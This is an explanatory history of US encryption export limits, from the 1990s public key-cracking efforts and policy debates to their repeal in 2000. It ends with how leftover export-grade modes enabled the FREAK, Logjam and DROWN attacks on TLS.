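Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, wrote a quick program to divide the key search among about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions. Most of the machines' usual users were on vacation, and the computing time cost him nothing. His announcement, reposted by a mailing-list user in *SSL message broken* (1995), gives an average speed of 850,000 keys per second. After eight days, having searched a little more than half of the keys, he could read the encrypted message, an order form from a fictional customer.

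Doligez wrote that the exportable protocol was supposed to be weak enough for governments to break but strong enough to resist amateurs, and that it had failed to resist them. Another team found the same key at almost the same time. *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, Clayton's survey of the public searches, explains that this team had to try nearly every key because it had started with the wrong half. In August, about 200 people working together solved a second challenge from Finney in 32 hours.

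RSA Data Security set a new series of challenges with cash prizes in January 1997. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in just under three and a half hours. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, says he used about 250 idle machines on a university network to test 100 billion keys an hour. A full search at that rate would have taken 11 hours, so he was somewhat lucky. The hidden message read "This is why you should use a longer key." A group organized by graduate students in Zurich took only a few minutes more. It then found a 48-bit key in 13 days, using up to 5,000 machines at once.

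### Breaking 56 bits

RSA's challenges also included a message encrypted with DES. A volunteer project called DESCHALL, led by Rocke Verser, Matt Curtin and Justin Dolske, attacked it over the internet. According to *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (Curtin and Dolske, 1998), a central server recorded which blocks of keys volunteers had tested. Each volunteer's computer requested a block, spent about half an hour of idle time testing it, reported back and requested another. The reports included extra data from the calculation so that the server could detect volunteers who only pretended to search.

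For most of the project, the server was an old 486-based PC on a 28.8-kilobit connection, which handled about 10,000 computers. A 200 MHz Pentium could test about a million keys per second. On the busiest day, around 14,000 machines together tested just under seven billion keys per second. The project ran for about three months and found the key in June 1997, after searching 52 percent of the possible keys. The organizers let only people in the United States and Canada download the program because they worried about breaking the export rules.

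A larger volunteer network, distributed.net, found a second DES key early in 1998. It was unlucky and had to search 88 percent of the keys, but it needed only 39 days.

Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, pointed out that nobody could use projects like these to attack real secret messages, because nobody could conceal a vast internet collaboration. A criminal or a spy would need a private machine. Cryptographers had been designing such machines on paper since 1977. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) described one that would cost $1 million and find a key in three and a half hours on average, but no one had publicly built such a machine.

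EFF did so in 1998. In its press release, EFF said it wanted to counter officials' claims that governments couldn't break DES, or that breaking one message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months. The project took less than a year and cost less than $250,000, most of it for research and design. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed* describes an ordinary PC controlling 27 circuit boards with more than 1,800 custom chips, housed in six cabinets recycled from old Sun computers. Each chip had 24 search units. A unit decrypted a small piece of the message with one key after another and checked whether the result could be ordinary text. If it could, the unit stopped and the PC applied stricter tests to that key. The attacker therefore didn't need to know any of the message in advance.

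The machine found the key to RSA's next challenge on July 15, 1998, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys in 56 hours. EFF published the full design in a book so that others could repeat the work, but only on paper, because the export rules might have made it a crime to post the same material online.

In January 1999, EFF's machine and distributed.net's volunteers worked together on a third DES challenge, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. They found the key in just over 22 hours, again after trying less than a quarter of the possible keys. EFF's machine supplied nearly half of their combined average search speed.

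The last column of the table shows how long each group would have needed to try every key, based on Clayton's average speeds. This removes the effect of luck.

| Search | Key length | Time taken | Keys per second | Full search at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doligez, August 1995 | 40 bits | 8 days | 850,000 | 15 days |
| 200 volunteers, August 1995 | 40 bits | 32 hours | 4.5 million | 2.8 days |
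| Goldberg, January 1997 | 40 bits | 3.5 hours | 28 million | 11 hours |
| Zurich group, February 1997 | 48 bits | 13 days | 144 million | 23 days |
| DESCHALL, June 1997 | 56 bits | About 90 days | 4.8 billion | 174 days |
| distributed.net, early 1998 | 56 bits | 39 days | 19 billion | 44 days |
| EFF, July 1998 | 56 bits | 56 hours | 89 billion | 9.4 days |
| EFF and distributed.net, January 1999 | 56 bits | 22 hours | 199 billion | 4.2 days |

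Search speed rose about 234,000-fold between the first search and the last, less than three and a half years later. Trying every 56-bit key takes only 65,536 times as much work as trying every 40-bit key. The January 1999 effort could therefore have tried every 56-bit key in less time than Doligez would have needed to try every 40-bit key, though the 200 volunteers of August 1995 could have tried every 40-bit key faster still.

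Most of the rise in speed came from recruiting more computers, writing better programs and building chips for this one job. Faster processors account for little of it. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it grows only about fivefold over the same period. An official who forecast the attackers' speed from the progress of ordinary processors would have badly underestimated it.

A 64-bit key took longer to break. Distributed.net started on one in 1997 and had tried 60 percent of the possible keys by October 2001. A 450 MHz Pentium III in Japan found the key in July 2002, but a technical fault kept the organizers from noticing until August, according to eWeek's *Distributed.Net Team Deciphers Message Encrypted in RC5-64*. By then the United States had stopped using 64 bits as the limit for mass-market products.

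### How long should a key have been?

Before most of the searches took place, seven cryptographers and computer scientists had tried to work out how long keys needed to be. Their report, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time, and at least 90 bits for new systems whose data had to stay secret for 20 years. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members stood to gain from looser controls, paid for the one-day meeting behind the report, but the report included its assumptions and calculations, so others could check them.

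They considered only symmetric ciphers, such as RC4 and DES, in which the sender and receiver share one secret key. (Public-key ciphers need keys at least ten times as long, because attackers have quicker methods than trying every key.) They assumed that attackers could break a symmetric cipher only by trying possible keys, and estimated how fast attackers with different budgets could do this. Attackers with small budgets would use spare computer time or field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are off-the-shelf chips that buyers can configure for a particular task, and those with larger budgets would order custom chips. The table gives the average time to find a key in late 1995.

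| Attacker | Budget and equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Almost nothing, idle computers | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker | $400, one FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000, FPGAs | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000, custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million, custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
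| Intelligence agency | $300 million, custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

A 75-bit key has 19 more bits than a DES key, so it takes 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, times as long to find. The intelligence agency that could find a DES key in 12 seconds would need about 70 days for a 75-bit key and would spend around $19 million on each one. The authors thought very few targets would be worth that.

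They got from 75 bits to 90 by assuming that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. That gives a little over 13 doublings in 20 years, and each doubling offsets one bit of key length, so they added 14 bits and rounded the total up. By the same rule, a 56-bit DES key in 1975 offered about as much protection as a 70-bit key in 1995.

The report underestimated the cost of an attack. EFF spent nearly as much as the corporate department in the table, but its machine would have needed 4.6 days for an average 56-bit key, more than 30 times the predicted three hours. Clayton also thinks the report's figures overstate what FPGAs could do. These errors barely affect the recommendation, because a 30-fold error in the attacker's speed corresponds to only about five bits of key length.

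By these figures, an exportable key in late 1995 could have stopped ordinary criminals but not the NSA. A 56-bit key would have held off a small business for over a year, while an intelligence agency with the right machine could have broken it in seconds. The actual limit of 40 bits was too short to stop even a hacker with no money. Even a 56-bit key would not have stopped a company willing to spend $300,000, and companies were among the rivals that exporters' customers most wanted to keep out.

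Any key-length limit also had to allow for computers getting faster, because an attacker can record a message today and decrypt it years later. A key that is just long enough at the time of export is too short for a trade secret that must be protected for 20 years.

### The cheap side of the contest

Blaze and colleagues noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. But each added bit doubles the attacker's work. If attackers become a thousand times faster, ten more bits restore the old level of protection, and if they become a million times faster, 20 more bits are enough. Changing a standard and replacing old products, however, can be slow and expensive.

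Users of DES had a clumsier option called triple DES, which encrypts the data three times with three different keys. This takes the user roughly three times as much computing, but a machine that could break ordinary DES could not come close to searching all the possible keys for triple DES.

A foreign programmer could double the length of an encryption key by changing a few lines of code, while a foreign buyer who wanted twice the computing power had to obtain roughly twice as much hardware or wait for faster chips. Diffie and Landau write that by 1998 users around the world expected 128-bit keys. Customers saw no reason to accept a shorter key when the longer one cost no more, though experts could object that the rest of a system was usually weaker than its encryption.

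## Why did the United States drop the encryption limits in 2000?

On September 16, 1999, the White House announced that American companies could soon sell encryption of any key length to nearly all private buyers abroad. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into effect on January 14, 2000. By then anyone could copy strong encryption from the internet, foreign companies were selling it, and several Americans had challenged the rules in court. Commercial pressure probably ended the limits, since the government had tolerated copying and foreign products for years and no court had forced it to act.

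### The government's case

A senior State Department official defended the limits by arguing that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to deny the United States information vital to its security. Armed forces had long used encryption to hide their messages on battlefields and aboard ships and submarines, and terrorists and drug smugglers could do the same. The official's statement is quoted in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

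Supporters of the limits pointed out that much of the traffic American agencies intercepted was not encrypted at all. The agencies therefore benefited whenever an ordinary product lacked good encryption, even if a determined foreign user could find it elsewhere.

The police had a similar concern about wiretaps and seized files. The National Research Council accepted that some criminal investigations and prosecutions would suffer significantly if investigators could not read suspects' encrypted messages.

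### The Clipper chip and key recovery

Officials also wanted American businesses to have good protection, so they looked for encryption that would resist everyone except the government. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. It used 80-bit keys, far too long for anyone to find by trying every possible key.

Each chip had its own permanent key. The government would split a copy of that key into two parts and give each part to a different federal agency, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Investigators with legal authority could collect both parts of the chip's permanent key, use them to recover the key for the call, and listen.

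The Clipper chip plan was voluntary, so criminals could buy a different phone. Foreign customers had little reason to choose a product whose keys American agencies held, and the NSA kept the cipher secret, so outsiders could not check it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, who later co-wrote the report on minimal key lengths, found a technical flaw. The receiving chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to test the block of data that let investigators recover the key. A user could try about 65,000 false blocks until one passed, then make an encrypted call that investigators could not unlock. Few manufacturers adopted the chip, and by 1996 the government had given up on it.

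The next plan, key recovery, allowed private companies to hold the keys, and the administration offered easier exports to firms that built it into their products. The National Research Council had already advised against promoting escrow aggressively. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale, and there was no evidence that it would solve the most serious problems the police faced.

The policy also hurt sales of products that had no key recovery. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reprints a September 1998 report by advisers to the Commerce Department, who said that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. The advisers thought these critics had misread the policy, perhaps deliberately, but also blamed American export rules that required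 an unrealistic degree of access.

### The National Research Council's advice

A committee of 16 people wrote the council's 1996 study, and 13 of them had clearance to see classified material. Those 13 concluded that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without the classified material. They found that it mattered in particular operations but not to the general direction of policy.

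The committee considered widespread private encryption inevitable in the long run and thought its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. It rejected the idea that encryption set privacy against law enforcement, because encryption that protects trade secrets also prevents crime. Its main recommendations were:

- No law should bar any form of encryption within the United States.
- Companies should be able to export 56-bit DES products easily, if they gave the government full technical specifications.
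- Approved foreign companies should be able to buy stronger products if they agreed to provide decrypted information in response to lawful requests.
- The government should relax export controls progressively but keep some of them, to "buy time" for its agencies to adjust.
- The agencies should develop new technical methods, which the committee expected to help them more than pushing escrow on an unwilling market.
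- Congress should seriously consider penalties for using encrypted communications with intent to commit a federal crime.

The committee also looked for the reasoning behind the 40-bit limit and found no specific analytical basis for it.

The government was slow to follow this advice and then went beyond it. It did not drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products until the end of 1998, after volunteers and EFF had publicly cracked 56-bit keys. A year later it allowed exports of products with any key length to private buyers, without requiring the access to decrypted data that the committee had recommended for stronger products.

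### Software that anyone could copy

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached users abroad. Programmers in several countries helped with the second version, which appeared in 1992 and used a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations but dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him.

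PGP's supporters also found a legal way to export it. The rules covered encryption programs on disks and online but not in print, so the supporters published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book. In 1997 they printed the code of a new version, which ran to thousands of pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and rebuilt the program. The Commerce Department had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but it did not stop these books.

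One copy of an encryption program abroad was enough for it to spread, because each user could make perfect copies for others at almost no cost. The National Research Council added that the countries the United States most wanted to eavesdrop on were the least likely to respect software copyright.

By 1992, the limits had failed for anyone willing to install PGP. It used 128-bit keys, and Blaze and colleagues thought about 75 bits were enough to defeat an intelligence agency. No limit could therefore be both low enough for an agency to break the encryption and high enough to match what people could already get.

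But most people did not install PGP. The council observed that separate security programs were less convenient than encryption built into ordinary software, and that companies were unlikely to rely on free programs without a reputable seller to support them. The 40-bit limit still restricted the many people who used whatever encryption came with their browser or office software, so copying alone would not have ended it.

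### Foreign products

Companies abroad could offer those ordinary customers a supported product. To find out how many did, Hoffman and colleagues updated a survey that a security company had run from 1993 to 1997. They posted requests on mailing lists and searched trade magazines, buyers' guides, and the web.

| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
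| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| Foreign makers and distributors | 474 | 512 |

Britain had the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used ciphers that the survey classed as strong, such as triple DES. Many of the others still used 56-bit DES.

Some foreign companies used the American limits to sell their own products. Baltimore Technologies, based in Britain and Ireland, sold a program called WebSecure for people whose American browsers had only 40-bit encryption. It sent their web traffic through a separate program that used 128-bit keys. Other foreign sellers suggested in their advertising that American products came with red tape and weak encryption.

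The survey has limits as evidence. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of it. It counted products rather than sales, so a program with ten users counted the same as one with a million. It also relied mostly on what sellers wrote about their own products, although the researchers had obtained some of them and judged them comparable in quality, on average, to American ones.

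The National Research Council had been less impressed by an earlier edition. The Council read the brochures and manuals for some of the products and found a British one that accepted a single character as a key and an Israeli one with a "super-password" supplied by the seller. American products were not necessarily better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography opened files protected by four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.

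Foreign competition had a bigger gap in ordinary software. A study released by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no foreign-made general-purpose programs with encryption. Foreign companies sold encryption as a separate product, while American companies sold the browsers, databases and operating systems that people already used. By 1999 this was changing in areas such as online banking and company networks, where customers wanted security as part of a larger system.

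American companies could also legally help foreign ones. They could sell a foreign partner a program without encryption, and the partner could then add its own. RSA Data Security, whose ciphers were the basis of the 40-bit agreement, announced in 1996 that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three men argued that encryption source code was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Their claim was difficult to judge because programmers read source code to understand a method, but a computer can also translate it into object code, the 0s and 1s that a machine runs.

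Philip Karn, a network engineer, tested the rules with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that contained complete programs for several strong ciphers. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export the book, but that a disk with the same programs required a license. Karn sued. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected his free-speech claim and held that it had no power to review the decision to treat the disk as a munition. In 1997 an appeals court sent the case back without overturning the ruling, because control of encryption exports had by then moved to the Commerce Department.

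The government defended the distinction by pointing out that a disk was much easier to use than a printed page, but the volunteers who scanned PGP showed that the extra work provided little protection.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short code that is hard to reverse. To show that this distinction was absurd, he wrote Snuffle, a program of fewer than four printed pages that turned a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him that he needed a license to publish it.

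On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that an author needed official permission before publishing. American courts accept such a requirement only if officials must decide quickly, a court can promptly review the decision, and the government has to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed on each count. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and the rules barred judicial review of final decisions.

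The majority called its holding narrow. It applied to source code as cryptographers used it and did not treat all software as speech. The dissenting judge thought most people wanted to protect their messages with encryption code, not to read the code itself. He considered exporting it more like supplying a lockbox than publishing an article. He therefore concluded that Bernstein could challenge how officials had applied the rules to him but not the rules as a whole.

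On September 30, 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* before a larger panel and withdrew the original panel's May opinion.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security could outweigh that protection if the government proved that the harm was real and that the rules would directly reduce it. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met this standard, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

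The courts therefore put pressure on the government but did not compel the change. When the White House announced its new policy, the only appeals court ruling against the limits was the Bernstein panel's, and an order barring their enforcement was on hold. Two weeks later that ruling was no longer in force, and the Junger ruling came after the new rules. The litigation probably did affect one provision of the January 2000 rule, which let people post freely available source code without review and so met much of Bernstein's complaint. The bureau said it added the provision partly to accommodate open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse.

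### Online trade and Congress

Encryption had been a specialist product, bought mainly by governments and banks. In the late 1990s, shops, insurers and households also came to need it to pay and exchange documents online. The Commerce Department's advisers reported in 1998 that business customers would not buy many kinds of software without encryption. An American company could therefore lose the sale of a whole system because its encryption was weak.

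Their example was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It entered online banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Four years later it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so most of the business that American competitors had lost was in other software.

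American software companies made about half of their sales abroad. Programming separate domestic and export versions was relatively cheap, but companies then had to market, support and maintain both, so many sold the weaker one everywhere. Netscape had a 128-bit browser for American customers, but foreigners could reach its download site, so it offered a weaker version there. Most of its American users had the weaker version too, because downloading it was easier than buying the boxed 128-bit version.

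Members of Congress from both parties proposed loosening the limits by law. In 1999 five House committees approved versions of one bill, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved another. Congress took no further action on either bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The administration's September announcement gave industry much of what it wanted. It also left officials in charge of the details, which a new law might not have done.

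The details of the new policy also suggest that trade was the main reason for it. Private customers, who mattered most to sellers, gained access to encryption of any key length, while officials kept the power to review many sales to foreign governments. In the January rule, officials promised to respond if the European Union freed encryption trade among its members and some other countries. In July 2000 the White House announced further changes, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* put into effect that October. The changes removed a 30-day wait and the special treatment of government buyers for exports to the EU and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia.

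Officials listed commerce alongside privacy, law enforcement and national security, without ranking them. Copying and foreign products also mattered because they weakened the argument that the United States had to accept lost sales to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands.

### What changed and what remained

The January 2000 rule removed the key-length limit for most sales but kept a system of reviews, reports and licenses.

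| Export | Treatment from January 2000 |
|---|---|
| Any product to a private buyer | Any key length, after a technical review. The exporter could ship after 30 days unless officials objected |
| Retail product to a foreign government | Any key length, after a review |
| Other product to a foreign government | License required, with a chance of favorable treatment for civilian uses |
| Any product to an American company's foreign subsidiary | No review |
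| Freely available source code | No review, but the exporter had to send officials a copy or the web address |
| Any of these to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria | Existing restrictions continued |

A product counted as retail if it was widely available and needed little support from the seller. Internet providers could use strong encryption to serve the public, but needed a license to run a private network for a government agency.

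Companies that had passed a review could lengthen the keys in their products without a second review. An executive only had to certify in a letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed. Two years earlier, lengthening a key from 56 to 128 bits would have moved most products into a stricter category.

The Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) described three continuing principles: review before sale, reports afterwards, and licenses that let officials examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organizations and "nations of concern". These let the government keep learning what companies' products could do, which was one of the original purposes of the controls.

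Much of this system still exists in 2026, in a lighter form. The Commerce Control List covers many products with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits, though exceptions let companies ship most of them without a license. For many products, companies classify the encryption themselves and send the government a yearly report. Officials still review some more sensitive items, including certain network equipment and products with non-standard encryption, and some sales to foreign governments still need a license. Since 2021, people who publish source code that uses standard encryption have not had to notify the government. Military encryption remains on the State Department's Munitions List.

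### Why the computer threshold survived

The government kept raising its speed threshold for computers, restated it in weighted teraflops in 2006, and still uses it. Each increase lifted controls on computers that had become common but kept them on faster, rarer ones, so officials could raise the threshold many times and still have something to restrict.

The government could not keep raising the key-length limit in the same way. Once a key is too long for any agency to find by trying every possible key, making it longer adds almost no protection against that attack. Customers in the late 1990s wanted 128 bits, which was already well past that point. A 128-bit limit would have allowed nearly everything the NSA could not read, but customers would not have accepted a limit low enough to help the NSA. The 64-bit limit agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1998 was already too low for the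 market when the United States adopted it.

The encryption limits were also easier to drop than the computer limits because they came from executive orders and agency rules, which the administration could replace in one step. Congress had written a reporting duty and a waiting period for computers into the 1998 act, so the President could not simply drop those requirements.

In 2000 the government stopped setting separate computer thresholds for military and civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries, but it made the difference between government and private buyers central to its encryption rules.

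### Did the limits buy useful years?

Senior intelligence officials had wanted a delay rather than a permanent ban, so the limits did not necessarily fail just because they ended. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. It reasoned that the controls had clearly reduced foreign sales of American products with encryption, that very few foreign companies offered ordinary software with encryption built in, and that American products made up a large share of the world market.

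The delay probably helped the agencies most against smaller governments, companies and individuals who relied on commercial software. It did not affect major powers, which designed their own encryption, or foreign targets that already used practically unbreakable systems. The limits had at most seven and a half years to affect users of commercial software, from the 40-bit agreement in July 1992 to the new rule in January 2000. The effective period was probably shorter, because few of these users would have used encryption in the early years anyway.

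The evidence is indirect, consisting mainly of market shares and the small amount of encrypted traffic rather than messages that the agencies could read only because of the limits. The committee also noted that few Americans used encryption, although they could legally buy any kind. This suggests that indifference to security explained much of the delay. The comparison is imperfect because the export limits had also led companies to put weaker encryption in the software they sold to Americans.

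## What harm did weak export encryption do after the rules ended?

The United States stopped limiting key length for most exports in January 2000, but browsers and web servers still supported the weak encryption that companies had added to comply with the limits. In 2015 and 2016, researchers described three attacks, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that exploited this weak encryption against people whose own software supported strong encryption.

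### Two strengths in one program

Netscape designed SSL, the protocol that protects web traffic, while the export limits were in force. An American website had to work with both domestic browsers, which used long keys, and exported browsers, which used short ones. At the start of each SSL connection, the browser therefore lists the combinations of ciphers and key lengths it can use, and the server picks one. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that two programs that supported strong encryption were supposed to choose it, while weak foreign browsers could still connect.

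The "export-grade" modes weakened the encryption in up to three places:

- RSA keys, which browsers use to send a server a secret, could have at most 512 bits.
- Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a secret, could use prime numbers of at most 512 bits.
- The key that encrypted the traffic itself had only 40 secret bits. In SSL 2, an early version, the browser sent the other 88 bits of a 128-bit key unencrypted.

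RSA and Diffie-Hellman are public-key methods, for which 512 bits is short. Researchers first broke an RSA key of this length in 1999.

Browser makers also built exceptions to the rules into their software. Some exported browsers contained strong ciphers but used them only with sites that held a special certificate, which at first only financial institutions had. Some sellers kept offering these certificates at a higher price long after the limits ended, which helped people keep using outdated browsers.

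Raising the limit to 56 bits led programmers to define more weak modes. *56-bit Export Cipher Suites For TLS* (Banes and Harrington, 2001) proposed that the IETF, which sets internet standards, adopt a set of modes with 56-bit ciphers and public keys of up to 1,024 bits. The draft's last update came a year and a half after the United States dropped the limit, and it expired without becoming a standard.

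The original export modes lasted much longer. TLS, the successor to SSL, still included them when it became a standard in 1999, according to the timeline in Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016). Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015) says they stayed after the rules changed because some software still depended on them.

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2006), published in April 2006, set out version 1.1, which prohibited the export modes. But the standard still let browsers offer these modes to older servers, in a passage that Dimcev (2010) quoted to other developers in *GnuTLS 2.8.6 vs RFC 4346 stringent EXPORT cipher suites condition*. Programmers did not always follow even this partial ban. According to a comment by azet (2016) on a code-sharing site, earlier releases of OpenSSL 1.0.1, a widely used encryption library, allowed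 export modes in TLS 1.2.

Keeping the old export modes on a server seemed harmless, because modern browsers no longer requested them and so should never have ended up using them.

### FREAK

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found the first attack by sending TLS programs messages in the wrong order and checking whether the programs rejected them (*A Messy State of the Union*, 2017). Several programs, including OpenSSL and Apple's library, did not, and accepted a 512-bit RSA key from a server even when they had requested an ordinary connection.

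An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a server could exploit this bug by changing the browser's opening message to request export mode. The server replied with a 512-bit key and a genuine signature, and the flawed browser accepted the key. An RSA key contains the product of two secret primes, and an attacker who finds those primes can read and alter the traffic.

Breaking an export key took about seven and a half hours and cost $104 in rented computing, which was too slow to attack a connection while it was being set up. But many servers created one export key at startup and reused it until they restarted. An attacker could break that key once, then use it for days against every visitor with a flawed browser.

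A University of Michigan team, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), tested all the HTTPS servers (web servers that use TLS) at public internet addresses every day. On March 3, 2015, the day the FREAK attack was announced, 26.3 percent of these servers accepted export-grade RSA. Among servers with certificates that browsers trust, the share was 36.7 percent. The attack also required a flaw in the browser, which most mobile browsers and most desktop browsers had.

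### Logjam

The second attack exploited a flaw in TLS itself and did not need a browser bug. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found the flaw and describe it in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019), an updated version of a 2015 paper.

In Diffie-Hellman, the two sides share a prime p and a number g, both public. One side picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The other picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Both can then calculate gᵃᵇ mod p, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper who can work out a or b can also calculate the secret.

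The server signed its choice of p and g, but the signature did not cover which mode the server was using, so an attacker could ask the server for export mode and pass the server's 512-bit prime to the browser as part of an ordinary connection.

Most of the work of finding a or b depends only on the prime p, so an attacker can do it in advance. Of the popular sites that supported the export mode, 92 percent used one of two primes. After about a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break a typical connection in 70 seconds.

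A March 2015 scan covered all public IPv4 addresses and the million most popular web domains. Of the 539,000 popular sites that used HTTPS, 8.4 percent supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Among 14.3 million servers with trusted certificates, 4.9 percent supported it, and the Logjam attack worked against connections to 3.4 percent of them.

### DROWN

In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) attacked modern connections through SSL 2, which SSL 3 had replaced in 1996. Most modern browsers did not support SSL 2, but many servers still did.

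The attacker recorded about 1,000 modern connections in which browsers had used the server's RSA key to encrypt a secret. The attacker then sent altered copies of the encrypted secrets to a server that had the same RSA key and accepted SSL 2. Each request asked for a 40-bit mode. The server's reply depended on whether the altered copy decrypted to a correctly formatted message, and the attacker could tell whether it had by searching the possible 40-bit keys. After about 40,000 requests, the replies revealed the secret from one of the recorded connections. The computing took less than eight hours and cost $440.

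The researchers scanned eight types of web and email service in January and February 2016. Only 17 percent of HTTPS servers supported SSL 2, but 33 percent were vulnerable, because many servers without SSL 2 shared an RSA key with a machine that supported it. A company that removed SSL 2 from its website could still be exposed if its email server supported SSL 2 and used the same key.

The table compares the share of servers open to each attack. For FREAK it counts servers that accepted the weak keys.

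| Attack | Weak part | Scan | All HTTPS servers | Servers with trusted certificates | Top million domains with HTTPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 512-bit RSA | March 3, 2015 | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman | March 2015 | – | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | 40-bit ciphers in SSL 2 | January–February 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% |

These figures measure exposure, not thefts. The researchers who announced DROWN had no reason to think that anyone had used the attack before then.

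### Why Americans were exposed too

The export rules distinguished between American and foreign customers, but a web server used the same software for both. An American site that wanted foreign visitors had to accept weak connections, and an attacker could then request one on behalf of an American visitor. The strong browser the rules allowed Americans did not protect them if it had the FREAK bug or accepted Logjam's short primes. In DROWN, the weak connection did not involve the browser.

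FREAK worked against some government websites, including those of the White House and the Internal Revenue Service, the FBI's page for tips, and the public site of the NSA, which had wanted exported encryption to be weak. An attacker could deceive visitors to the NSA's site but not break into the agency, because the site held no state secrets and an outside company, Akamai, delivered its pages.

A week after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues' list of popular sites that still accepted weak RSA keys included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It also included foreign banks, such as the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. Many of the people the export limits had originally left with weak encryption were therefore at risk again.

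### The rules or the maintenance?

The FREAK attack required both the export rules and slow maintenance. Without the rules, programmers would have had no reason to write a special mode with 512-bit keys, or the code that wrongly accepted those keys. The attack would also have failed if companies had deleted that mode at any time in the 15 years after the rules changed.

In the Logjam scans, only 118 of the popular sites used a 512-bit prime in ordinary connections, but an attacker could force one on about 45,100. Nearly all of the exposure to such short primes therefore came from the export mode.

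Old encryption tends to stay in use whether or not a law required it. Adrian and colleagues also found a similar weakness that did not come from the export rules: many servers used the same few 1,024-bit primes in ordinary connections. They estimated that a government could spend roughly $13 million on hardware that would complete the advance calculations for one of these primes in a year. The government could then listen in on connections to 17.9 percent of popular HTTPS sites without altering them.

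DROWN had the most mixed causes. SSL 2 had serious flaws apart from its 40-bit modes, and the attack's method of learning from a server's replies dates from 1998. According to a later IETF draft, variants of this method reappear every few years because the defense is hard to program correctly. Operators also roughly doubled the number of vulnerable servers by choosing to share RSA keys between them. But the export rules made the general attack affordable by leaving only 40 bits to search.

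A faster version of the DROWN attack, which relied on bugs in OpenSSL, took under a minute on one processor and worked against 26 percent of HTTPS servers. The main bug was in the code for keys sent partly unencrypted, which SSL 2 needed for its export modes. Another bug let an attacker select an export mode even if the server's operator had turned it off. The export modes thus made the software more complicated, which created further risks for operators who thought they had disabled them.

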